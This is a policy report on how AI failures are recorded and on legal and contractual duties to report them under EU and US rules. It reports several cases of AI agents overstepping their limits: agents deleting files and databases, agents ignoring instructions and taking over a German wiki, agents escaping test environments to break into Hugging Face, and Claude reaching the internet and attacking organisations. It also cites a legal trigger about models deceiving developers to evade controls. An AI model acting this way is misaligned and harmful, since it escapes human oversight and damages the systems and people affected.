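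Four of the 16 entries describe AI that failed at its task or acted wrongly. One is the Australian case. In another, an assistant deleted a law professor's lecture notes, and in a third, the EU's biometric border system caused long queues. The fourth is the SHL survey, which the monitor counts as one incident although it describes many workers' experiences. The other 12 include scams, job forecasts and Norway's limits on new data centres. Dividing the monitor's total by any measure of AI use would therefore not give a failure rate.

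Two people could make a useful count from Atherton's 109 entries, which all have public titles and sources. They would first exclude deliberate misuse. For each remaining entry, they would separately record who first noticed the failure and whether the output went to the public, to an organisation's staff or straight into other software. They would allow "unknown" and publish both sets of labels beside the entry numbers, so that others could check the disagreements. They could then repeat this with another 148 entries that Atherton lists from May to July.

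A language model could help with most of the database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that already classifies the entries under five taxonomies, and a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers. But a model can't recover facts that the news article left out, such as whether anyone read the output.

Atherton classes seven entries as failures of agents and workflows, and their titles alone show that in each case the people affected could see that something had happened. In four, an agent deleted files or databases. One involved a 13-hour outage of an Amazon cloud service, and the other two took place in public on open-source software projects.

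None of the 109 titles describes a language model that entered a plausible but wrong value for another program to use. The closest one describes an older kind of system, a machine-learning program at the betting company Betfair that reportedly failed to flag a customer before his gambling-related suicide in April 2021. The entry appeared about five years after his death.

### Adverse events with AI medical devices

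Some registers collect mandatory reports instead of relying on news coverage. In the United States, makers and importers of medical devices, and facilities such as hospitals that use them, must report certain problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps the reports in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report a death or serious injury, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five if urgent action is necessary.

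*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 devices with AI functions to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two product types account for 594 of the reports (63%): a machine that identifies microbes, with 319 reports, mostly of wrong identifications, and a home blood-glucose monitor, with 275.

Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their breakdown doesn't support a figure as high as 98%. The FDA gives each type of device a product code, and the four codes with the most reports cover 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%, so four individual devices can't account for more than that. The reports are still heavily concentrated, but the exact comparison with devices without AI is doubtful.

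A high count of reports in MAUDE doesn't mean that a device is dangerous. The maker may report more diligently, or more people may use the product. In one glucose report, the user had tried an expired test strip. A system for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but both concerned emergency alerts that never reached the right people. MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device, so these counts can't be converted into rates.

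Many reports lack basic facts. All 943 omit the place of the event. The date is missing from 32%, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 13%. Manufacturers sometimes asked users for more information and got no answer.

The categories can also be misleading. Both reports marked as deaths describe deaths that the family or the company did not link to the device. One injury was attributed to a false negative in a heart scan, but the company later traced it to an analyst's mistake. MAUDE also has codes for the kind of problem, which *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* maps to 27 broad categories. One of these covers both AI and ordinary software, so the category alone can't distinguish a model's wrong prediction from a program crash.

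Some AI errors don't fit a report about one patient. Babic and colleagues describe a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease. If the patient is healthy, nobody can call that a malfunction, because the prediction left a 20% chance of no disease. But if the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly wrong. Only someone who compares all 100 predictions with the outcomes can see this, and the rules don't require anyone to file such a comparison.

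Doctors may also stop using a poor tool without reporting it. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency triage program that staff find unhelpful and learn to ignore. Because it has injured nobody, no one reports it, and other hospitals may keep buying it.

### Crashes with automated driving

Crashes are much clearer events for a regulator to ask about. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has required named companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems or Level 2 systems. Automated driving systems do all the driving under certain conditions, while Level 2 systems control steering and speed but require a human driver to stay attentive.

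NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out which crashes companies must currently report. The vehicle's driving automation system must have been on at some point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. A company has five days to report if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs a tow, and many crashes with only property damage go into a monthly report.

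The order named 106 companies in May 2026. NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,704 for Level 2 systems, not counting updates. The combined total is nearly ten times the number of reports Babic and colleagues found for AI medical devices over 14 years. The comparison shows how much more a regulator receives when companies don't first have to decide whether the software malfunctioned. It doesn't show which technology is more dangerous, since companies must report a crash even when the other driver was at fault.

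NHTSA publishes the data every month and says the Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations. It doesn't collect the distance each company's vehicles travel, because it designed the order as an early warning rather than a way to compare companies. If one company reported 40 crashes over 20 million miles and another reported 10 over two million, the first would have four times as many reports but less than half the crash rate. The public data would show only the crash counts.

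The reports also depend on what the manufacturer knows. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cautions that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some manufacturers hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them and mentions that the system was on.

Manufacturers can be slow to learn of even fatal crashes. Two in early 2024 involved Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system. According to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, two weeks later from a social media post. It learned of the second, in Philadelphia, a month later, when investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) contacted it.

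Ford was already collecting data from these cars. According to the NTSB, one of Ford's programs recorded part of the San Antonio trip but stopped about five and a half minutes before the crash. Another sent its last sample six seconds before impact. In Philadelphia, where two people died, the car's system started an emergency call about two seconds after the crash. Ford built these programs to evaluate its product or summon help, and neither purpose required Ford to tell the people responsible for crash reports.

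Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require reports from any manufacturer that has the technical ability to detect a crash. NHTSA kept its rule that a company must report a crash once it receives information about it from any source, including the news. The NTSB recommended requiring new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of any reportable crash.

Even a complete set of reports would leave out some of what outsiders need. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential, including the description of what happened. NHTSA also decided against requiring reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies. The register therefore can't show how often a driver prevented a crash that a system was about to cause.

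### What makes a register informative

| Register | What leads to an entry | Measure of use | Automatic detection of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Someone submits a public report, usually a news article | None | None |
| OECD monitor | Software finds a news story about harm or possible harm | None, though it compares incidents with all AI news | Detects articles, not failures |
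| MAUDE | Someone with a duty to report learns of a death, injury or dangerous malfunction | None | Not required by the reporting rules |
| NHTSA crash reports | A company learns of a crash with a listed outcome | None, since companies don't report mileage | Often good for automated driving systems, uneven for Level 2 |

Of the four registers, the crash register is the most informative about individual events because its trigger for reporting, such as an airbag opening, leaves little to judgement. For MAUDE, the reporter must decide whether a device malfunctioned and whether this could injure someone, which is much harder when the device's output is a prediction that was always uncertain. Incidents enter the news registers, in effect, when an editor thinks the story will interest readers.

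None of the four has a good measure of use. Automatic detection can make up for some other weaknesses, as the difference between the two driving technologies shows. But it can also distort comparisons by making a manufacturer with better sensors look worse than its competitor.

The hypothetical insurer could keep a register with all three features. Its software would create an entry whenever anyone changed a field that the model had filled in and the scoring program had already used. It would also record the number of claims. If staff or claimants prompted 40 corrections in 10,000 claims, the rate would be 0.4 per 100 claims. Another insurer with 15 corrections in 2,000 claims would have fewer entries but a higher rate, 0.75 per 100.

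That register would still miss the healed-back error if the claimant accepted the low offer and nobody reopened the file. To find such errors, the insurer would also have to check a random sample of claims. Staff could then compare the error rate in that sample with the rate of corrections to estimate how many errors the automatic entries were missing.

### Why surveys and registers disagree

In surveys, workers commonly report relying on unchecked AI output and making mistakes with AI, yet the registers contain few ordinary errors from inside organisations. Part of the gap is due to different definitions, since the AI Incident Database covers only harm or near harm. If an employee sends a colleague a wrong figure and the colleague corrects it, both may report a mistake in a survey, but the database's editors would not class it as an incident.

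Many of the errors may also do little damage. Pan and colleagues found that teams often limit agents to reading data, test the agents' changes in an isolated environment, or offer the agents only to staff at first. A wrong suggestion then wastes an engineer's time but doesn't change a customer's account. This could also explain why the seven agent failures in Atherton's list were conspicuous, since deleting a database does real harm and attracts attention.

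Under-reporting is also certain to play a part, because it affects even the most serious harm. People died in the two BlueCruise crashes and the law required a report, but the manufacturer didn't know about them for weeks. The NTSB concluded that regulators can't get critical information unless the manufacturer is aware of crashes and the data are consistent. A false entry in a claims file leaves no physical evidence, and in most places no one has to report it.

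All three explanations are probably true to some extent. The existing surveys and registers can't show how much each one contributes, because they don't cover errors that nobody noticed, but a random check of outputs could. Suppose an insurer reviewed 1,000 old claims and found 20 wrong entries that no one had reported. If 19 of them had made no difference to the claimant, minor harm would explain why most of the errors went unreported. If 12 had led to lower offers, the registers would be missing incidents that belong in them.

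## Legal duties to report failures

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws on advanced models require a company to report an output just because it was wrong. Whether anyone must report a failure depends on the kind of system, the harm that followed and who found out about it. Such laws are new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. The governors of California and New York signed their own laws later that year.

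If a model silently omits a penicillin allergy from its summary of a patient's medical record, a doctor who relies on the summary may prescribe a drug that could kill the patient. Depending on where this happens, the law may require a company to report the failure within ten days, or may not require anyone to report it.

### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's most detailed reporting rules cover high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. For hospital software, the provider is usually the integrator, not the developer of the model inside it.

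Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products after sale. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
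- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The final deadline depends on the harm.

| Serious incident | Days to report after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" that harms people's shared interests in several EU countries | 2 |
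| Death | 10 |
| Any other serious incident | 15 |

A provider that doesn't have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that might affect the search for causes. This last rule is useful for language models because an integrator that replaces the model too soon might make the failure impossible to reproduce.

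Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, national authorities must immediately report every serious incident to the European Commission. The Commission could therefore notice if a hospital in Spain and one in Poland had the same problem with the same model, which neither hospital could see alone. But the article doesn't require the provider of an AI system to tell the developer of the underlying model.

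Article 26(5) requires deployers, such as the hospital, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. A deployer that can't reach the provider takes over the provider's reporting duty. Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months, whereas OpenAI normally keeps API logs for 30 days.

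Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Articles 26 and 72 oblige companies to look for failures, while Article 73 applies only after someone has found one. But a provider without access to patients' records would depend on hospitals to notice if a summary left something out.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules. According to the regulation, technical standards and national authorities weren't ready for them. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 26 is among the postponed provisions, so deployers don't yet have duties under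 it.

Articles 72 and 73 belong to a different chapter, which the Omnibus didn't postpone, so they have formally applied since August 2, 2026. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. Providers therefore probably don't have to file ordinary Article 73 reports before December 2027. The Omnibus also gives the Commission until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires, which would be very late if providers already needed such plans.

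A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit was sold before the rules start, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. For example, if a private hospital installed a summary tool in 2029 that had first gone on sale in July 2028, neither the hospital nor the provider would have these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

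It is less clear whether replacing the language model inside a product counts as a significant change to its design. If it does, the exemption may not last long, because companies often replace models within months. Otherwise, a product could keep its exemption through several replacements of the model, which is the part most likely to omit an allergy.

The Omnibus also changed where some reports will go. A company that developed both the high-risk system and its underlying model will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. For example, OpenAI would report there about a hiring tool built on its own model, but an independent company that built a similar tool on someone else's model would report to a national authority. Reports about AI in medical devices and other regulated products will still go to national authorities.

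### Awareness and indirect causes

The AI Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft on September 26, 2025, and held a consultation on it until November 7 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). A later Commission work plan, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, still listed the guidance as a document to develop during 2026. As of early December, there was no sign of a final version, so the details may change.

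The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* takes a broad view of indirect causes, counting an AI failure as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. In one of the draft's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The missing allergy closely resembles this example, so the provider couldn't avoid reporting just because a doctor wrote the prescription. But the draft excludes harm that results from users' own unexpected errors, so a provider might argue that no reasonable doctor would have relied on the summary alone.

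The draft is narrower about which harms count as serious. A reaction that puts the patient in hospital or prolongs a stay would count. If a pharmacist spots the omission before anyone takes the drug, the provider has nothing to report, even though the tool malfunctioned. The Commission would require reports of interference with fundamental rights only when it is significant and on a large scale, such as when a credit-scoring system excludes people from certain neighbourhoods.

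The draft doesn't define awareness, although every deadline depends on it. It interprets the deployer's duty to inform the provider "immediately" as a 24-hour limit, but that period also begins only after the deployer identifies a serious incident.

Suppose a nurse sees the patient's reaction on March 3. On March 20, a pharmacist notices that the summary left out the allergy, and on May 10 a hospital review connects the omission to the reaction. If the provider learns each fact on the same day as the hospital, its 15-day deadline could be March 18, April 4 or May 25, depending on when it counts as being aware of the incident.

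Under EU guidance on medical devices, the reporting period starts when any employee or representative of the manufacturer first receives information about a potentially serious incident. The AI draft bases its list of serious health harms on the same guidance but doesn't include this rule.

Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for assuming that each incident has one failure and one cause. If one model leaves the allergy out of the summary and a second model then selects penicillin, the draft's test still works, because correcting the summary would have prevented the harm. The test works less well when several systems each contribute a small error and no single correction would have prevented the harm.

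### Developers of general-purpose models

The main reporting duty in the AI Act that already applies is in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies. Under Article 113, this duty has applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

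The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets the deadlines in days that Article 55 lacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives these deadlines as five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. As in Article 73, the deadlines are ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

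The Code doesn't restrict reports to high-risk systems or to the developer's own products. A model's developer could therefore have to report a death caused by a customer's software, even if it had never heard of the software before. But the developer would first have to learn of the death and its model's part in it. A hospital that bought its summary tool from an integrator may not know whose model the tool contains.

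Hennis (2026), who writes for a company that sells AI compliance training, notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code also requires developers to consider near misses when they assess risks or update their safety documents. They don't have to report near misses, so the AI Office may not hear about failures that nearly caused harm, even when the developer knows about them.

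An incident in 2026 showed how unclear the threshold is. In May, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a little-used German wiki. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. Hennis doubts that the law required one, since nobody died and there was no obvious serious harm to property. The Commission didn't disclose when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

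OpenAI didn't file a formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

Such uncertainty would normally encourage companies to stay silent. To reduce that incentive, the Code states that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission says the same in its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

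### The planned EU investigations

The Commission may soon have to decide how far these rules reach. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic also said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the AI Office's October inquiries as the first test of enforcement.

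The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

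The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. Article 55 also applies only after a model is on the market, and OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in chiefly to a model it had never released. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

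A decision would clarify what developers must disclose about their own tests, but it would clarify less about failures at customers. Hugging Face, a technology company, detected the attack on its own systems, whereas a hospital that receives a faulty summary may have no sign that anything has gone wrong.

### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

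The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

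A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

These definitions exclude ordinary mistakes, however many people they harm. If an update made a model omit patients' allergies at hundreds of hospitals and 60 patients died, the death toll would be high enough. But omitting an allergy isn't one of the listed types of behaviour, so the developer would probably have nothing to report under SB 53.

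An incident in a customer's deployment can be reportable, because the Act doesn't limit where the harm must occur. If a customer's agent carried out a destructive enough cyberattack, the developer would have to report the attack after discovering it. The customer wouldn't have to report anything, although the state must give the public a way to report incidents.

New York's RAISE Act will add a shorter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the governor's announcement, the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and amendments in early 2026 brought its definitions close to California's and set a start date of January 1, 2027. The shorter deadline won't help with the missing allergy, because it applies to the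 same narrow class of incidents.

In the Hugging Face break-in, an AI agent attacked another company's systems from start to finish. Two of California's four reporting triggers require death or injury, and neither was reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the break-in showed a need for better requirements to share information.

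President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Outside auditors may find failures that a developer would otherwise have kept to itself, but none of these steps requires anyone to report a customer's AI failure by a set date.

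### Rules for banks and connected products

Some older laws apply to a company's computer systems whether or not they contain AI. Since January 2025, Article 19 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major information technology incidents to their regulator. The firm must report an incident even if the fault began in a supplier's model.

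DORA's deadlines are much shorter than the AI Act's. A firm must send a first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the fuller one.

An incident is major if it affects critical services and meets other criteria, usually at least two. These include affecting more than 10% of the clients who use a service, lasting more than 24 hours and costing the firm more than €100,000. An insurer would probably have to report a 36-hour outage of its claims model that affected 12% of its clients.

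A wrong answer from a working model is much less certain to count as an incident. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. Its detailed rules treat data as damaged when an unauthorised change makes them inaccurate or incomplete. But the hypothetical insurer has authorised its model to fill in the field for pre-existing conditions. A false "yes" about the healed back comes from an authorised source, so the insurer could reasonably conclude that it had no incident to classify.

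DORA requires larger firms to check every month whether smaller incidents with the same apparent cause would together count as a major incident. This rule would suit AI failures well, but Article 73 has no equivalent for harms too small to report individually.

DORA will also limit what financial firms report under the AI Act. Under the Commission's draft guidance, Article 73 would require firms covered by DORA to report only breaches of fundamental rights when they use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. This would avoid duplicate reports of system outages. But a wrong credit score might not have to be reported under either law if it isn't a DORA incident and doesn't affect people's rights on a large scale.

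Another EU law covers products with a model built in. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. A manufacturer might have to report that someone hacked a talking toy through its language model, but the law wouldn't apply if the toy told a child how to light a match and no hacker was involved.

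### One missing allergy in three settings

At an EU hospital, the duty to report depends first on what the provider sells the summary tool for. If the tool is meant to inform treatment, it is probably a medical device, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies. When a patient has a severe reaction, the manufacturer must report it to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if the patient dies or suffers a serious deterioration that the manufacturer hadn't anticipated. Some countries, including Germany, also require hospitals to report.

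Device law also covers incidents that might have led to serious harm, so the manufacturer may have to report the omission even if the pharmacist catches it in time. Harm to health will still be reported under device law after the AI Act's high-risk rules start applying to medical devices in August 2028, because Article 73 of the Act requires reports about these devices only for breaches of fundamental rights. The main addition is that the hospital will have to tell the manufacturer about a serious incident immediately.

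The full Article 73 procedure would apply to a high-risk system that isn't a medical device. This might include an emergency triage tool, although many such tools will also be devices. From December 2, 2027, the hospital would have to inform the provider within 24 hours, if the draft guidance stands. The provider would then have 15 days to tell the national authority, or ten after a death. In December 2026, neither of them has a duty to report under Articles 26 and 73 yet.

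Suppose a US health insurer uses a pipeline to review doctors' requests for coverage. A doctor prescribes an expensive antibiotic because the patient is allergic to penicillin. An AI model in the pipeline leaves the allergy out of its summary, so the next program finds no reason to pay for the expensive drug, and the insurer refuses. While the patient waits, the infection gets worse. The doctor can appeal and may well guess that the insurer overlooked the allergy.

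The insurer isn't a frontier developer, so it has no duty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and the model's developer has no critical safety incident to report. Many state insurance regulators have adopted a model bulletin on AI from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Under it, they expect insurers to have a written programme for governing their AI systems and to provide records on request. The bulletin doesn't set a deadline for reporting a wrong output, and none of these rules requires anyone to report the missing allergy.

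An ordinary office tool can make the same kind of mistake. It might leave out a colleague's nut allergy when summarising replies to a dinner invitation, and the colleague might end up in hospital. The tool isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so neither the employer nor the company that sold it has a duty to report the failure under Article 26 or 73. Workplace safety law might require the employer to report the injury, but the employer would probably attribute it to the caterer rather than the tool.

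In the EU, the developer of the model might still have to report. Read literally, Article 55 and the Code require a report when even one person's health is seriously harmed, whatever product the model was in. The developer would have 15 days to report after learning that its model was involved, but it would probably never find out. Some lawyers might also object that a duty meant for systemic risks shouldn't cover a single incident like this.

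| Setting | Who must report in December 2026 | To whom and by when | What will change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU hospital, tool is a medical device | The manufacturer, and in some countries the hospital | National device authority, within 15 days, or 10 for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration | From August 2028, the hospital must also tell the manufacturer immediately |
| EU hospital, tool is high-risk but not a device | Nobody under Articles 26 and 73 | No deadline | From December 2027, the hospital informs the provider and the authority immediately, and the provider reports within 15 days, or 10 for a death |
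| US insurer's pipeline | Nobody under the rules described here | No deadline | Nothing when the RAISE Act takes effect |
| Ordinary office tool | Nobody under Articles 26 and 73 or the US state laws, though in the EU possibly the model's developer | EU AI Office, within 15 days, or 10 for a death | No change planned |

The table omits one possible duty in the hospital case. If the tool runs on one of the most capable models, the model's developer may also have to report the failure to the AI Office under Article 55, but only if the developer learns of it.

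### When the clock starts

Every deadline in these laws starts when somebody becomes aware of the incident, discovers it or determines that it happened. A company can therefore report months after a failure and still be on time. In New York, a developer that takes six weeks to determine what happened may then have another 72 hours to report it. Ford's late discovery of two fatal BlueCruise crashes shows that a company can be slow to learn of a failure even when the harm is obvious.

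An example with invented numbers shows how few failures an authority would hear about. A group of hospitals produces 100,000 summaries a month with a triage tool that is high-risk but not a medical device, and 20 of the summaries leave out an allergy. Most of these patients don't need the drug they're allergic to, or somebody notices the omission in time, but one patient a month has a serious reaction. If staff traced every reaction to the summary, the authority would receive one report a month. If they traced only a third, it would receive one every three months, or one for every 60 omissions, even if the provider met every 15-day deadline.

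A duty to report that begins only when a company becomes aware of a failure can also discourage it from looking. If a provider compares a sample of summaries with the original records, it may find errors that have harmed patients and then have to report them. It can avoid that duty by not checking. Article 72 should counter this by making monitoring compulsory, and the Code of Practice calls for developers to monitor their models after release. But the effect will depend largely on how strictly regulators judge monitoring plans. A weak plan, such as one that only counts complaints, might be hard to prove inadequate if the guidance doesn't require random checks.

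Lawmakers can't easily solve this by counting the reporting deadline from the date of the failure, because a hospital can't report within 15 days something that no one could have found for a year. It would be fairer to count from when a company knew or should have known about the incident. That would penalise a provider for ignoring obvious complaints, but lawyers would have to argue about how much checking was reasonable.

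### The case for high thresholds

One reasonable argument for high thresholds is the cost of reporting. If 500 hospital groups like the one in the example each reported all 20 omissions, authorities would receive 10,000 reports a month. At two hours each, these would take 20,000 hours, or about 125 full-time jobs. Most of the reports would concern patients who came to no harm. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules partly because the cost of complying was higher than expected. Small companies would find the extra paperwork hardest to afford.

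Too many minor reports can also hide serious ones. The European Commission gives this reason for reading Article 73 narrowly on fundamental rights, as it wants to filter out incidents that don't require action from the authorities. An official who has to read 10,000 reports a month may overlook the one that describes a new and dangerous fault.

Reports may also need to be kept confidential. A useful report about the missing allergy might contain the patient's medical history and the provider's instructions to the model, and a report about a break-in could help other attackers. California exempts critical incident reports from its public records law for such reasons, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary without names. Companies may report more openly if they trust the regulator to keep the details private. But when a report is confidential, a hospital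 that uses the same model won't receive a warning unless the regulator or the developer decides to send one.

These arguments are stronger against requiring a separate, urgent report for every error than against collecting totals. EU device law already has a middle level, called trend reporting. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in incidents that aren't individually serious if the increase could significantly affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks. For the summary tool, a rise from 20 omissions a month to 60 could trigger one report instead of 60. The report wouldn't need to identify any patients, and it could reach the authority before anyone had a serious reaction. But somebody would still have to check enough summaries to notice the increase.

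## What contracts say about failures

A contract could require reports that the law doesn't. For example, an insurer might promise to tell a developer about the model's wrong answers, and the developer might promise to warn customers about known faults. The standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic contain neither promise. Large customers can negotiate different terms but rarely publish them.

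### The standard terms side by side

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to notify Anthropic promptly if they believe that someone has compromised their account or is attacking the service. Any other feedback is optional. OpenAI's services agreement also requires customers to report unauthorised access. Customers therefore do not have to report errors in a model's output, such as wrong entries in an insurer's claims files.

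OpenAI must email a customer if one of its updates materially reduces what the services can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract. This clause doesn't cover faults that OpenAI discovers later, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it will correct defects. Anthropic's terms provide for notice when it suspends a service or changes the terms, but not when it finds a fault. They didn't require Anthropic to publish its account of the three bugs of 2025.

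The OpenAI clauses described here took effect on May 31, 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a post on the company's developer forum. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists a newer version dated January 1, 2026, which keeps the limits on liability and the right to end the contract. Anthropic's terms were still dated June 17, 2025 when ConductAtlas copied them in October 2026.

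Google's rules are harder to summarise. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five developers' terms and found it difficult to tell which of Google's several documents applied to a given product. The strictest clause is in Google Cloud's *ADDITIONAL TERMS FOR GENERATIVE AI PREVIEW PRODUCTS*, which cover models that Google hasn't fully released. Customers may use these models only for evaluation and testing, and may not disclose the output to a third party without Google's written permission. A customer that found a serious error during testing would need that permission to show the faulty output to another customer or an outside researcher. The September 2025 version of the terms already included the ban on disclosure.

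Carahsoft, a reseller that supplies software to US government agencies, offers a version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* that is somewhat more favourable to the buyer. In it, Anthropic warrants that it developed the services to operate in line with its model cards, the documents that describe each model. The terms also state that freedom-of-information law may require an agency to release material that Anthropic considers confidential. A journalist might therefore obtain records of a failure at a federal agency, whereas a private insurer could keep similar records to itself. Anthropic would get advance notice of a release and could seek an exemption.

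| | OpenAI, services agreement | Anthropic, commercial terms | Anthropic, through Carahsoft | Google Cloud, preview products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the text | May 31, 2025 (newer version dated January 1, 2026) | June 17, 2025 | Undated | Later than September 18, 2025 |
| Must the customer report model failures? | No, only unauthorised access | No, only a compromised account or an attack | No, only a compromised account or an attack | Set by Google's other cloud terms |
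| Must the developer report a known fault? | Only if an update materially reduces functionality | No | No | Set by Google's other cloud terms |
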